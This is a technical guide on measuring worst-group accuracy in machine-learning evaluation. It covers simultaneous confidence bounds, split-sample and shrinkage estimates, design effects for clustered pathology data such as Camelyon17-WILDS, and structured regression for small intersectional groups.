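The standard approach is to compute *simultaneous* lower bounds on accuracy, one for each group. *Principles in harmony* (2026) defines 95% simultaneous bounds as bounds that are all below the true accuracies in at least 95% of repeated tests. The Bonferroni method divides the allowed 5% error by the number of groups, so with four groups each bound may be wrong 1.25% of the time. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 4 × 1.25% = 5%. The Šidák method instead allows each bound an error rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/4) ≈ 1.27%, which is exact when the groups' results are independent. The difference is negligible, and Bonferroni is also valid for overlapping groups such as those in CivilComments.

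Suppose a model trained for robustness gets the following results on the Waterbirds test set. The bounds are exact one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds.

| Group | Correct | Accuracy | Ordinary 95% lower bound | Bonferroni lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2,097 of 2,255 | 93.0% | 92.0% | 91.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 1,980 of 2,255 | 87.8% | 86.6% | 86.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 567 of 642 | 88.3% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
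| Waterbirds on water | 584 of 642 | 91.0% | 88.9% | 88.1% |

The lowest Bonferroni bound is 85.2%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy is above 85.2% on every group. Waterbirds on land have the lowest bound, even though another group has the lowest score, because they have fewer test images than that group. Computing a bound only for the lowest-scoring group would miss this lower bound.

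If the only claim is about the worst group, the evaluator doesn't need the correction and can report the lowest of the *ordinary* bounds, 86.0%. The ordinary bound for the truly worst group is above that group's true accuracy at most 5% of the time. The lowest of the four bounds can't be higher than that group's bound, so it too is above the true minimum at most 5% of the time. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (Li, Fan and Yang, 2026) proves a version of this for clinical trials, where the minimum is a treatment's smallest benefit across several ways of ranking the outcomes.

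The ordinary bounds support the claim that no group's accuracy is below 86.0%, but not the joint claim that accuracy is above 92.0% for landbirds on land and above 88.9% for waterbirds on water. To make joint claims about several groups, the evaluator needs the bounds in the Bonferroni column.

The ordinary method is also conservative when several groups are tied for the lowest accuracy, because the lowest bound is too high only if all of their bounds are too high. In Li and colleagues' simulations with six analyses, bounds designed to be right 97.5% of the time were right 97.4% to 99.4% of the time.

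The same reasoning applies to decisions. If the company in the last section requires more than 85% accuracy on every group, it can test each group at the usual 5% level and approve the model only if all the tests pass. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains that when every test must pass, one lucky result can't by itself get a model wrongly approved. However, requiring every test to pass also makes it harder for good models to be approved. With 283 examples per group, a model that is 90% accurate on all four groups passes each test about 80% of the time but passes all four only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all four to 80% takes about 457 examples per group.

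*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses a bootstrap to compute simultaneous bounds for large collections of overlapping groups. It lets the margin subtracted from each group's accuracy vary between groups, because a single margin wide enough for the smallest groups would make the bounds for the large ones too low to be useful.

### Upper bounds do need one

Showing that a model is *bad* on some group requires an upper bound on its accuracy there, and choosing the lowest scorer does make that bound less reliable. If four groups are tied, bad luck in any one of them is enough to push the reported upper bound below the true minimum, so an ordinary 95% bound holds only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) derives the mirror-image result for the treatment group with the largest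 effect. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) found the expected 90% coverage in simulations with two tied groups, and its corrected bound raised coverage to about 95%.

A Bonferroni correction also gives a valid confidence interval for the lowest group accuracy. With four groups, a two-sided 95% interval runs from the lowest of the ordinary 97.5% lower bounds to the lowest of the upper bounds, where each upper bound is computed with an error of 2.5%/4 = 0.625%. In the Waterbirds example, this gives 85.6% to 89.5%. The ordinary interval for landbirds on water, the lowest-scoring group, is narrower, at 86.4% to 89.1%, but it isn't a valid interval for worst-group accuracy.

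Tighter methods exist, mostly from clinical trials, where researchers want to know how well a drug works in the patients it seems to help most. *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) uses a bootstrap that moves each group's estimate a fraction 1 − n^(r − 0.5) of the way towards the most extreme one, so that nearly tied groups can still come out as the most extreme in a resample. The user has to choose r between 0 and 0.5. With n = 5,794, setting r to 0.1 moves the estimates 97% of the way, while 0.4 moves them 58%.

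Another approach computes an interval that is valid given which group was most extreme. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) notes that such intervals are longer than the resampling ones because they must hold whichever group is selected. Berman and colleagues add that these intervals can become infinitely long when the top groups are close. With only four or sixteen groups, Bonferroni's simplicity probably outweighs the small reduction in interval width from either method.

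### Naming the worst group on one half and measuring it on the other

Splitting the test set removes the selection problem when estimating accuracy for the particular group selected as worst. The evaluator randomly divides each group's examples into two halves, finds the lowest-scoring group in the first half, and reports that group's accuracy on the second. Because the second half played no part in the selection, the estimate is unbiased for that group and an ordinary confidence interval is valid.

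But the group that scores lowest on one half of the examples may not be the worst one. Suppose a model has true accuracies of 88% and 90% on two groups of 180 examples each. With 90 examples from each group, the better group scores lower about a third of the time. The accuracy measured on the other half therefore overestimates worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points on average, while the lower of the two accuracies on all the examples would underestimate it by about 0.55 points. Splitting also makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

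Berman and colleagues compared ways of recovering some of the lost precision. Cross-fitting swaps the roles of the two halves, repeats the procedure and averages the results. It did best at removing bias when the options were nearly tied, but its intervals missed the true value too often in small samples. When one option was clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate was best. If the lowest-accuracy group differs between the halves, the cross-fitted average does not estimate either group's accuracy.

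Splitting therefore makes most sense for publishing a claim about a particular group, such as "this model gets 70% of harmless comments about Muslims right". The second round of labelling described earlier has the same advantage without giving up half the data, because it uses new images.

### Shrinking the extremes

Shrinkage pulls each group's score towards the average of all the groups, and pulls noisier scores harder. In the version that Berman and colleagues test, the new estimate is

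w × (group's score) + (1 − w) × (average score), with w = v/(v + s²),

where s is the group's standard error and v is the variance of the true accuracies. The evaluator can estimate v with Lum and colleagues' first correction.

If four groups of 200 examples score 87%, 89%, 91% and 93%, the variance of their scores is 6.7 squared points. Sampling noise accounts for about 4.5 of that, so v, the variance in true accuracy between groups, is about 2.2. The lowest group has a sampling variance s² of 5.7, so the weight on its own score, w = v/(v + s²), is about 0.28. The rest of the weight goes to the 90% mean, which raises the group's estimated accuracy from 87% to 89.2%.

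Shrunken scores are right on average across groups but not for any particular group, as *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) points out, and their intervals can be especially unreliable for a group far from the rest. A group whose true accuracy is 87% gets an estimate that is too high, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety measure. With four groups, v is also very uncertain. Shrunken scores are a reasonable addition when there are dozens of groups, but they shouldn't replace the raw scores.

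### When the worst group changes

None of these methods helps if the worst group in the test set is not the worst group in later data. FMoW-WILDS, the collection of satellite images from five world regions, shows how large the change can be. The table shows accuracy averaged over three ERM models that its creators trained on images from before 2013 and tested on new locations from the same period and on images from 2016 onwards.

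| Region | Before 2013 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

Europe had the lowest accuracy on the earlier images, but its half-point gap with Asia is too small to tell which region was really worse. On the later images, Africa fell from second best to worst, 23 points below the next-lowest region. An evaluator who picked Europe as the worst region from the earlier images and checked only Europe on the later ones would have reported a worst-region accuracy of 55.6%.

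The worst group can also change when the model changes. Marchenko and Somov tested prompts for detecting toxic comments in six languages, scoring each language by the average of its accuracies on toxic and harmless comments. One prompt raised the score for Amharic, originally the worst language, by a statistically significant 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Reporting only the minimum would have hidden most of the improvement for Amharic.

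There are two ways to combine results from models trained with different random seeds. One is to average the models' lowest group accuracies. The other is to average each group's accuracy over the seeds and then take the lowest average. The first result is never higher than the second. For example, if one model gets 50% and 60% on two groups and another gets 60% and 50%, the first method gives 50% and the second gives 55%.

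In FMoW-WILDS, the two methods give almost the same result. They give 58.3% and 58.4% on the earlier images, and both give 32.3% on the later ones, where accuracy was much lower for Africa than for the other regions. The results differ more for the ERM models in CivilComments. Accuracy on toxic comments mentioning other religions was 57.4%, but the average of the five models' lowest group accuracies was 56.0%, probably because the models didn't all have the same worst group.

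The average of the minima is the better summary for someone who will deploy a single trained model, because it describes what one run typically gives. But adding seeds doesn't remove its downward bias, because every model's minimum includes test-set noise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) reports this average and notes that its worst-group figure is not the lowest of the group averages it shows, and other papers should do the same.

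### What a report should print

A report should give each group's definition, number of test examples, number correct, accuracy and single-group interval. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox prints a Wilson interval for each group. Readers can use the counts to recompute any of the bounds above.

For the worst group, it should add:

- which group scored lowest, and which others are close enough that they could be the true worst
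- how many groups the minimum covers, including any that the evaluator merged or dropped
- whether the evaluator fixed the groups before seeing the results, since Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test afterwards
- a lower bound or interval for the true minimum, with the method used
- with several seeds, the average and standard deviation of the minima, and each group's average over the seeds

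For the Waterbirds example, the summary could read: "Worst-group accuracy was 87.8%, for landbirds on water (1,980 of 2,255 correct). The four groups were fixed before testing. The 95% interval for the true minimum is 85.6% to 89.5%, based on Clopper-Pearson bounds with a Bonferroni correction on the upper side. Waterbirds on land scored 88.3% and may be the true worst group. These results are for one trained model."

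## When test examples come from the same patient, slide or site

The formulas in the last two sections assume that test examples are independent, which fails when many examples come from the same source. In pathology, one glass slide of tissue can supply thousands of test images, all with the same patient, stain and scanner. If the stain causes a model to make errors, it may get most of these images wrong. The test set then holds much less information than the same number of independent images would, and the usual standard error can be 20 times too small.

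### How Camelyon17-WILDS is put together

Koh and colleagues built Camelyon17-WILDS from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. They cut the slides into 96 × 96 pixel patches, and the task is to predict whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain any tumour. Models train on 302,436 patches from three hospitals. A fourth hospital supplies 34,904 patches for validation, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for the test.

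The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), the sample patches from Utrecht's university hospital are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen's. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence Field for Histopathology* that these patches come from nine patients. Neighbouring patches can share two thirds of their area because the cutting window moves 32 pixels at a time. Slides with larger tumours contribute more tumour patches. One slide that Koh and colleagues picked at random held about 6% of the test set.

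Half of the patches in every split contain tumour, but Koyun (2026) found in *PRISM*, a comparison of pathology models, that most of each hospital's tumour patches come from two or three of its slides.

### The design effect

Suppose a test set consists of clusters of m examples, and the scores of any two examples in a cluster have correlation r. If each score has variance v, the sum of the scores in one cluster has variance mv, plus rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. That comes to mv × [1 + (m − 1)r], whereas independent scores would give mv. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by

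design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

*Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of examples N by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent examples that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)r].

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 600 rows of data, 20 per subject, and a correlation of 0.6 between rows from the same subject. The design effect is 12.4, so the 600 rows carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

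At 70% accuracy, the naive standard error for the Camelyon17-WILDS test set is √(0.7 × 0.3/85,054), or 0.16 percentage points. If the ten slides are equal in size, with about 8,505 patches each, and the within-slide correlation r is 0.05, the design effect is about 426. The effective sample size is then about 200, and the standard error is 3.2 percentage points.

The value 0.05 is illustrative but not extreme. If the correlation arises because some slides are harder than others, r is the variance of the slides' true accuracies divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. At 70% accuracy, an r of 0.05 means that slide accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

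| Correlation r | Standard deviation of slide accuracies | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 85,054 | 0.16 points |
| 0.01 | 4.6 points | 989 | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 10.2 points | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 0.10 | 14.5 points | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 0.20 | 20.5 points | 50 | 6.5 points |

Adding patches from the same slides barely increases the effective size. The derivation in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that a single cluster of any size is worth at most 1/r independent examples. Ten slides with an r of 0.05 are therefore worth at most 200. Taking only 100 patches from each slide would give an effective size of 168, so the other 84,000 patches add about 32.

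Even small clusters widen the margin of error. If CelebA's 180 test photographs of blond men showed 60 men three times each, and the intraclass correlation r were 0.3, they would be as informative as about 112 independent photographs. The 95% margin of error at 90% accuracy would be 5.5 percentage points instead of 4.4.

When clusters are unequal, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by N. If three slides each held a quarter of the Camelyon17 patches and the other seven shared the rest equally, the effective size at an r of 0.05 would drop from 200 to about 102.

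Even this version assumes that a cluster's size is unrelated to its scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), which studies the related problem of setting a score threshold, gives an example where they were related. The simple formula predicted that clustering would multiply the threshold's standard deviation by 5.55, but resampling the clusters gave 4.46. In Camelyon17, slides with large tumours might well be easier or harder than others, so it is safer to measure the variation between slides directly than to guess r.

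### One hospital is a sample of one

Whether the patches count as independent depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim about the model's accuracy on | Independent units in the test set |
|---|---|
| More patches from the same ten slides | Up to 85,054 patches |
| New patients at the same hospital | 9 patients |
| New hospitals | 1 hospital |

The naive standard error describes the first claim, which hardly anyone cares about. The 3.2-point figure applies to the second. The test set gives no standard error for the third, because computing a standard deviation between hospitals takes at least two hospitals. Adding more slides from the fifth hospital, however many, would not show whether results at a sixth would be better or worse.

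*KHiM-Mamba* (2026) trained a whole-slide classifier on the earlier Camelyon16 dataset and tested it separately at each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.948, 0.865, 0.956, 0.946 and 0.877. Testing only at the second hospital would have made the model look much worse than testing only at the third.

The five values average 0.918, with a standard deviation of 0.043. A standard 95% prediction interval for one more hospital extends 2.78 × 0.043 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.13, on either side of the average, so it runs from about 0.79 to 1.05, capped at the maximum of 1. This interval is very wide, and it is valid only if the next hospital resembles these five, which are all in one small country.

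### The official score is not worst-group accuracy

Koh and colleagues score models on Camelyon17-WILDS by average accuracy over all test patches, which measures how well a model performs on data from a hospital absent from its training set. Because this score is not a minimum over groups, it shouldn't appear in a table beside worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds or CelebA without a note.

The average can hide a large difference between the two labels. Siddique and colleagues trained three kinds of model from scratch and tested them at both held-out hospitals, using neither for model selection. Evidence Field is their own small classifier.

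| Model | Hospital | Normal patches | Tumour patches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Validation | 92.6% | 25.3% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Test | 90.7% | 44.5% | 67.6% |
| Vision transformer | Validation | 90.2% | 62.1% | 76.1% |
| Vision transformer | Test | 86.6% | 47.9% | 67.3% |
| Evidence Field | Validation | 92.2% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| Evidence Field | Test | 87.8% | 85.7% | 86.8% |

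If each combination of hospital and label is a group, the worst-group accuracies are 25.3%, 47.9% and 76.7%. The first two models are practically tied on the official score. All three do worst on tumour patches, and missing a tumour is the more dangerous kind of error. These patches also come from very few slides. If three slides supplied nearly all of a hospital's tumour patches, the effective number of those patches would be at most 60 at an r of 0.05.

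In the official data, the labels are balanced within each hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't help a model guess the label. Hospital therefore isn't a spurious attribute in the sense used for Waterbirds. Accuracy drops at the test hospital because its images are unfamiliar to the model. A slide's appearance may be a shortcut, though, since a few slides hold most of the tumour.

Researchers who want a spurious correlation with hospital have to create one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* crosses the hospital with the tumour label to form groups, as Waterbirds does with background and bird. It also keeps the correlation in the validation data, which left too few minority examples to choose between models reliably. *CIV-DG* (2026) subsamples the patches so that an artificial binary variable correlates with the hospital. Three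 existing methods then had average accuracies of about 92% but worst-group accuracies of only 68% to 70%.

Other papers use hospitals or slides as groups without adding a correlation. Koh and colleagues trained group DRO with each training hospital as a group, and its accuracy on the test hospital averaged 68.4%, slightly below ERM. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) uses slides as groups, adding an indicator for each slide to its statistical correction to account for differences in staining. Because "worst-group accuracy on Camelyon17" can refer to quite different quantities, papers need to state the groups each time they report it.

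### Why early scores were so unstable

The first ERM results on this test set varied a lot across random seeds. Koh and colleagues trained the same network with ten seeds and got a mean accuracy of 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. At the validation hospital, the mean was 84.9% and the standard deviation was 3.1 points, partly because they stopped training at the point where validation accuracy was highest. They ask researchers to run ten seeds on this dataset instead of the usual three.

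As with the CivilComments seeds, this spread comes from training, and the uncertainty about other slides and hospitals comes on top of it.

Koh and colleagues checked whether the test hospital's images were simply hard by moving one of its ten slides into the training set and testing on the other nine. Accuracy on the nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. With ten seeds for each figure, the gain is about three standard errors. The unfamiliar hospital therefore seems to cause most of the difficulty, although they tried only one slide and another might give different results.

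*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a similar instability across many kinds of model. On most datasets, a model's accuracy on data from its training distribution predicted its accuracy on shifted data very closely. But on Camelyon17-WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% at the test hospital. A linear fit between the two accuracies had an R² of 0.40, where 1 is a perfect fit, and averaging each model over ten random seeds barely changed it (0.39).

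They suspected that related test patches were part of the cause and tried to reproduce the effect with CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. They took k photographs from each of two classes, airplanes and cats, and made altered copies until the test set had 10,000 images. With one or two originals per class, the fit between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a newer version of it was very poor. It improved from an R² of 0.66 to 0.94 as k rose into the hundreds, and the models' scores scattered much less. Making the *training* set repetitive in the same way weakened the fit far less, and R² was still 0.89 with two originals per class.

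The experiment shows that a test set of 10,000 images can behave like a very small one, but it doesn't prove that this happened on Camelyon17. When Miller and colleagues randomly varied the colours of the training patches to imitate differences in staining, R² on the unchanged test patches rose to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over seeds. Much of the instability therefore came from how well each model happened to handle one unfamiliar stain. Both explanations can be true, because every patch from the single test hospital tests the model on the same stain.

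### Current results

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. *HypCBC* (2026) reports 94.0% for ERM at the test hospital, with a spread of 0.2 points over five runs. Models pretrained on large pathology collections do very well. Koyun fitted linear classifiers to the features of eight *foundation models*, large pretrained networks that people adapt to many tasks. Each classifier was trained on one of the five hospitals and tested on another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The average AUROC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, which wasn't built for pathology, to 0.996 for the pathology model Virchow2.

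Good scores still depend on how people train and select the model. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) trained four standard image networks on four hospitals and saw AUROC drop by 7% on average at the fifth. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a general image model. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on the training hospitals classified 53.1% of the test hospital's patches correctly, compared with 73.2% for a checkpoint from the same run chosen using the test hospital's unlabelled images.

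The 94.0% is also more uncertain than the 0.2-point spread between runs would imply. With an r of 0.05, the standard error for new slides from the same hospital would be about 1.7 points.

A model that scores well at a new hospital may still rely on where an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the features of ten foundation models identified the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on those features misclassified an image, they tended to confuse it with images of other classes from the same hospital.

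Developers are reducing this dependence. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres and includes Camelyon data. The benchmark's robustness index measures whether the images a model represents as similar share their biology or only their hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that contrastive fine-tuning raised the average index of every model tested, by 0.05 to 0.37, and that the largest gains on any one dataset were on Camelyon.

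Hospital information in the features does little harm until hospital and label are correlated in the training data. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) gradually strengthened that correlation and found that accuracy fell substantially for most combinations of foundation model and slide classifier. Camelyon17-WILDS can't test for this weakness because each of its training hospitals has balanced labels. A model with 94% accuracy on it could still fail if retrained on data in which one hospital supplied most of the tumours.

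### Building a test set from clustered data

Data should be split by patient or site, because the score will be too high if patches from one slide end up in both the training and test sets. Koh and colleagues' one-slide experiment suggests how much. Including a single slide from the test hospital in the training set raised accuracy by about 12 points, even though no slide was in both sets. Their second validation set shares its 30 slides with the training set, and ERM scored 93.2% on it.

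Splitting by slide can unbalance the labels. When Koyun split by slide within hospitals, the share of tumour patches ranged from 0.1% to 83% between the parts, so Koyun went back to splitting by patch and treated the scores within a hospital as upper bounds. Siddique and colleagues kept patients separate and accepted the imbalance. About 76% of the patches in their test at the training hospitals were normal, and ResNet-18 had 91.0% accuracy there but found only 65.9% of the tumour patches. Reporting accuracy separately for each label solves most of this problem, so it is rarely necessary to let the same patient appear in both the training and test sets.

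**Add sites before slides, and slides before patches.** Suppose a model's accuracy is about 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between hospitals and 10 points between slides within a hospital. The squared standard error for new hospitals is then

25/(hospitals) + 100/(slides) + 1,975/(patches),

where each count is a total for the whole test set and 1,975 is the variance left within slides.

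| Hospitals | Slides | Patches | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 85,000 | 5.9 points |
| 1 | 100 | 85,000 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.2 points |

Five thousand patches from ten hospitals are far more useful here than 85,000 from one. Pathologists' time is the main limit. Only 50 of the 1,000 slides in the original Camelyon17 collection have tumour outlines. Outlining a small region on many slides would probably be a better use of their time than outlining a few slides completely.

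If the slides are of equal size, the evaluator can compute the error from whole clusters by treating each slide's accuracy as a single observation. Suppose the accuracies on ten slides are 52%, 58%, 63%, 66%, 70%, 72%, 74%, 78%, 82% and 85%. Their mean is 70% and their standard deviation is 10.5 points, so the standard error is 10.5/√10, or 3.3 points. With only ten slides, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, which gives 62.5% to 77.5%. The naive interval, which treats every example as independent, would be 69.7% to 70.3%.

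For clusters of unequal size, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a *clustered standard error*. It amounts to subtracting the overall accuracy from each example's score, adding the differences within each cluster, squaring each cluster's total, and adding the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of examples.

A *cluster bootstrap* does the same job for almost any measure, including AUROC. It works like the ordinary bootstrap but resamples whole patients, keeping all the patches of each patient drawn. Siddique and colleagues resampled the test hospital's nine patients 2,000 times. ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.766, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.845, so even with 85,054 patches we can't rule out that it ranks them no better than chance. Evidence Field's interval was much narrower, from 0.905 to 0.963.

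Bootstrap intervals from so few clusters are too narrow, by nearly a fifth with ten slides of equal size. The evaluator should also resample the units that the claim is about, so a claim about new hospitals requires resampling hospitals. If the test set covers only one hospital, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width, as it did for the perfect score earlier.

Results should include accuracy for each slide and site, so that readers can estimate the uncertainty. *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) reports a mean of 0.955 and a standard deviation of 0.099 for one of its AUROC measures over 44 Camelyon17 tumour slides. If the slides are independent, the standard error is about 0.015. Readers could not calculate this from a single figure pooled over all patches.

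The report should also say whether the average weights patches or slides equally, because the two averages measure different things. In the example from *The Exceedance Design Effect*, where each question supplied many rows, weighting questions equally instead of rows lowered the result from 89.1% to 84.1%.

If the hospitals are the groups, each one needs enough slides of its own. When each hospital's measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points, a model that is equally good at five hospitals will have a measured worst-hospital accuracy about 3.7 points too low on average. If the groups are single slides, accuracy usually varies too much for the minimum to be a useful measure. A low percentile is more stable. Koh and colleagues use one for Amazon reviews written by thousands of people, scoring models by the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers.

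## What to do when a group stays too small

Suppose the smallest group in a test set has 25 examples and a model gets 18 of them right. Its measured accuracy is 72%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 52% to 86%, so the model could be close to guessing on this group or only slightly worse than elsewhere. Groups this small are common when an evaluator divides the data by several attributes at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) samples 5,000 patients from a diabetes dataset and divides them by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the 32 groups have fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients are Hispanic women over 80.

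The evaluator has five options, and it makes sense to try them in this order:

1. Collect more examples of the group.
2. Pool several data splits, or merge the group with a similar one.
3. Use the results of other groups to improve the estimate.
4. Generate synthetic test examples.
5. Report that the data don't support a conclusion.

Collecting more examples is the first option to try because it needs no assumption about how the model behaves. It doesn't always yield enough, though. Sutariya and Petersen wanted 35 X-rays for every combination of label and racial group, but some combinations had fewer than that in a collection of 41,168.

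The next easiest option is to pool splits. CelebA has 182 blond men in its validation set and 180 in its test set. If nobody used the validation set to choose the model, the evaluator can score it on all 362, which cuts the margin of error at 90% accuracy from 4.4 points to 3.1. Cross-validation would use all 1,749 blond men in the dataset. It trains several models, each without one part of the data, and tests each on the part it didn't see, so it measures the training method rather than any single model.

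Merging two groups assumes the model is about equally accurate on both. Comparing their raw accuracies is a weak check, because with 25 examples the difference has to exceed about 18 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

### Shrinkage with two groups

Shrinkage, introduced earlier for dozens of groups, gives a group's own score the weight v/(v + s²), where v is the variance of true accuracy between groups and s² is the sampling variance of the group's score. Suppose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so v is 25 squared points. Suppose also that a second group has 400 examples and the model gets 360 right, or 90%. Then s² is 2.25 for this group and 80.6 for the group of 25.

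The weight is then 0.92 for the large group and 0.24 for the small one. The centre is an average of the two scores, each weighted by 1/(v + s²):

(90/27.25 + 72/105.6) / (1/27.25 + 1/105.6) = 86.3%.

The small group's estimate is then 0.24 × 72% + 0.76 × 86.3% = 82.9%, an increase of 11 points with no new examples. The large group's estimate is 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 86.3% = 89.7%.

| Assumed standard deviation between groups | Weight on the small group's own score | Small group's estimate | Large group's estimate |
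|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.24 | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| 11 points | 0.60 | 76.5% | 89.9% |
| 20 points | 0.83 | 73.6% | 90.0% |

The answer depends on v, and two groups give almost no information about it. Half the squared difference between their scores is 162. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 41 leaves 121, whose square root is the 11 points in the middle row. The true figure could easily be 5 or 20 points.

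Shrinkage assumes that the small group's accuracy comes from the same distribution as the other groups' accuracies. A spurious correlation gives reason to doubt this, even with enough groups to estimate v well. The shortcut helps on the large groups and hurts on the small ones, so shrinkage changes the estimate most for the group that is least like the rest.

An evaluator can check whether a method overestimates accuracy by trying it on a minority group with plenty of examples, such as the 2,255 landbirds on water in the Waterbirds test set. They apply the method to a random 25 of these examples, compare the estimate with the accuracy on all 2,255, and repeat this a hundred times. If the estimates are too high on average, the method will probably overestimate accuracy on the smaller minority groups too.

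### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues' method replaces the single centre with a pattern built from the attributes. It works on one row per group, not one row per patient:

1. Compute the raw score of each group, such as its accuracy. These scores are what the regression predicts.
2. Describe each group by a list of features. In the diabetes data there are 10 indicators for single attribute values (such as "Hispanic" or "female"), 32 indicators that each mark one group, and 7 explanatory features, such as the group's average number of recent hospital stays.
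3. Fit a linear model to the scores. The squared error for each group is divided by the variance of its score, which they take to be σ²/n for a group of n patients, with σ² estimated from all groups together. Large groups therefore count for more.
4. Add a lasso penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and choose λ by 10-fold cross-validation.

When λ is zero, the single-group indicators reproduce each group's raw score exactly, and when λ is very large, every group gets the same weighted average.

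To see what happens in between, hold the rest of the model fixed and suppose that a group's raw score is r points below what the other features predict. Minimizing the penalized error over that group's own coefficient gives a correction of

r − λσ²/(2n) points, or zero if this is negative.

If λσ²/(2n) is 10 points for a group of 25, it is 1 point for a group of 250. When the simpler pattern predicts 90% and the raw score is 72%, the group of 25 gets an estimate of 82% and the group of 250 gets 73%. A group of 25 that scored 81% would get 90%, because the penalty removes the whole difference when it is less than 10 points.

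Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow here because the penalty biases the estimates. Herlihy and colleagues use the lasso to select features, then refit with a penalty only on the features it rejected. They repeat this procedure on artificial scores, made by adding resampled residuals to the fitted scores, and take the interval from the spread of the results.

To measure the errors, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 evaluation sets of 5,000 from them. Structured regression had a much lower average error than raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. They chart this reduction but don't give a single figure for it. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the truth about as often as they should. Simpler shrinkage estimators were about as accurate but had no standard method for computing intervals.

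The drawback shows in their speech recognition example, where five commercial systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women. The regression moved both groups' estimates towards the average, which made the worst group look better than it did on its raw score.

### Why a spurious correlation breaks an additive pattern

When structured regression has too little data to use the indicator for a single group, it adds up the effects of the separate attributes instead. This sum can't describe a spurious correlation, because the effect of an attribute such as the background then depends on the label. For example, a land background raises accuracy on landbirds and lowers it on waterbirds.

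The invented classifier gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 80% of landbirds on water and 95% of waterbirds on water. If the effects of bird and background simply added up, its accuracy on waterbirds on land would be

99% + 95% − 80% = 114%.

The true figure is 60%. Adding effects on the log-odds scale, which keeps predictions below 100%, gives a prediction of 99.8%. Pulling the score of a small group of waterbirds on land towards either prediction would be worse than using the raw score.

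The prediction improves if the evaluator replaces the background feature with an indicator for whether the background matches the label, so that both minority groups share a value. When the background matches, the effect of a waterbird label is 95% − 99% = −4 points. Applying that effect to the other minority group's accuracy gives a prediction of 80% − 4 points = 76%. This is still 16 points too high, but it is plausible enough to shrink towards.

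The pattern is also easy to check, because if label and background have additive effects, the sum of the two majority accuracies minus the sum of the two minority accuracies should be near zero. For the invented classifier it is 99 + 95 − 80 − 60 = 54 points. Even with only 25 waterbirds on land, the standard error of this figure is about 10 points, so a 54-point departure from additivity would be obvious, but a 10-point departure would not.

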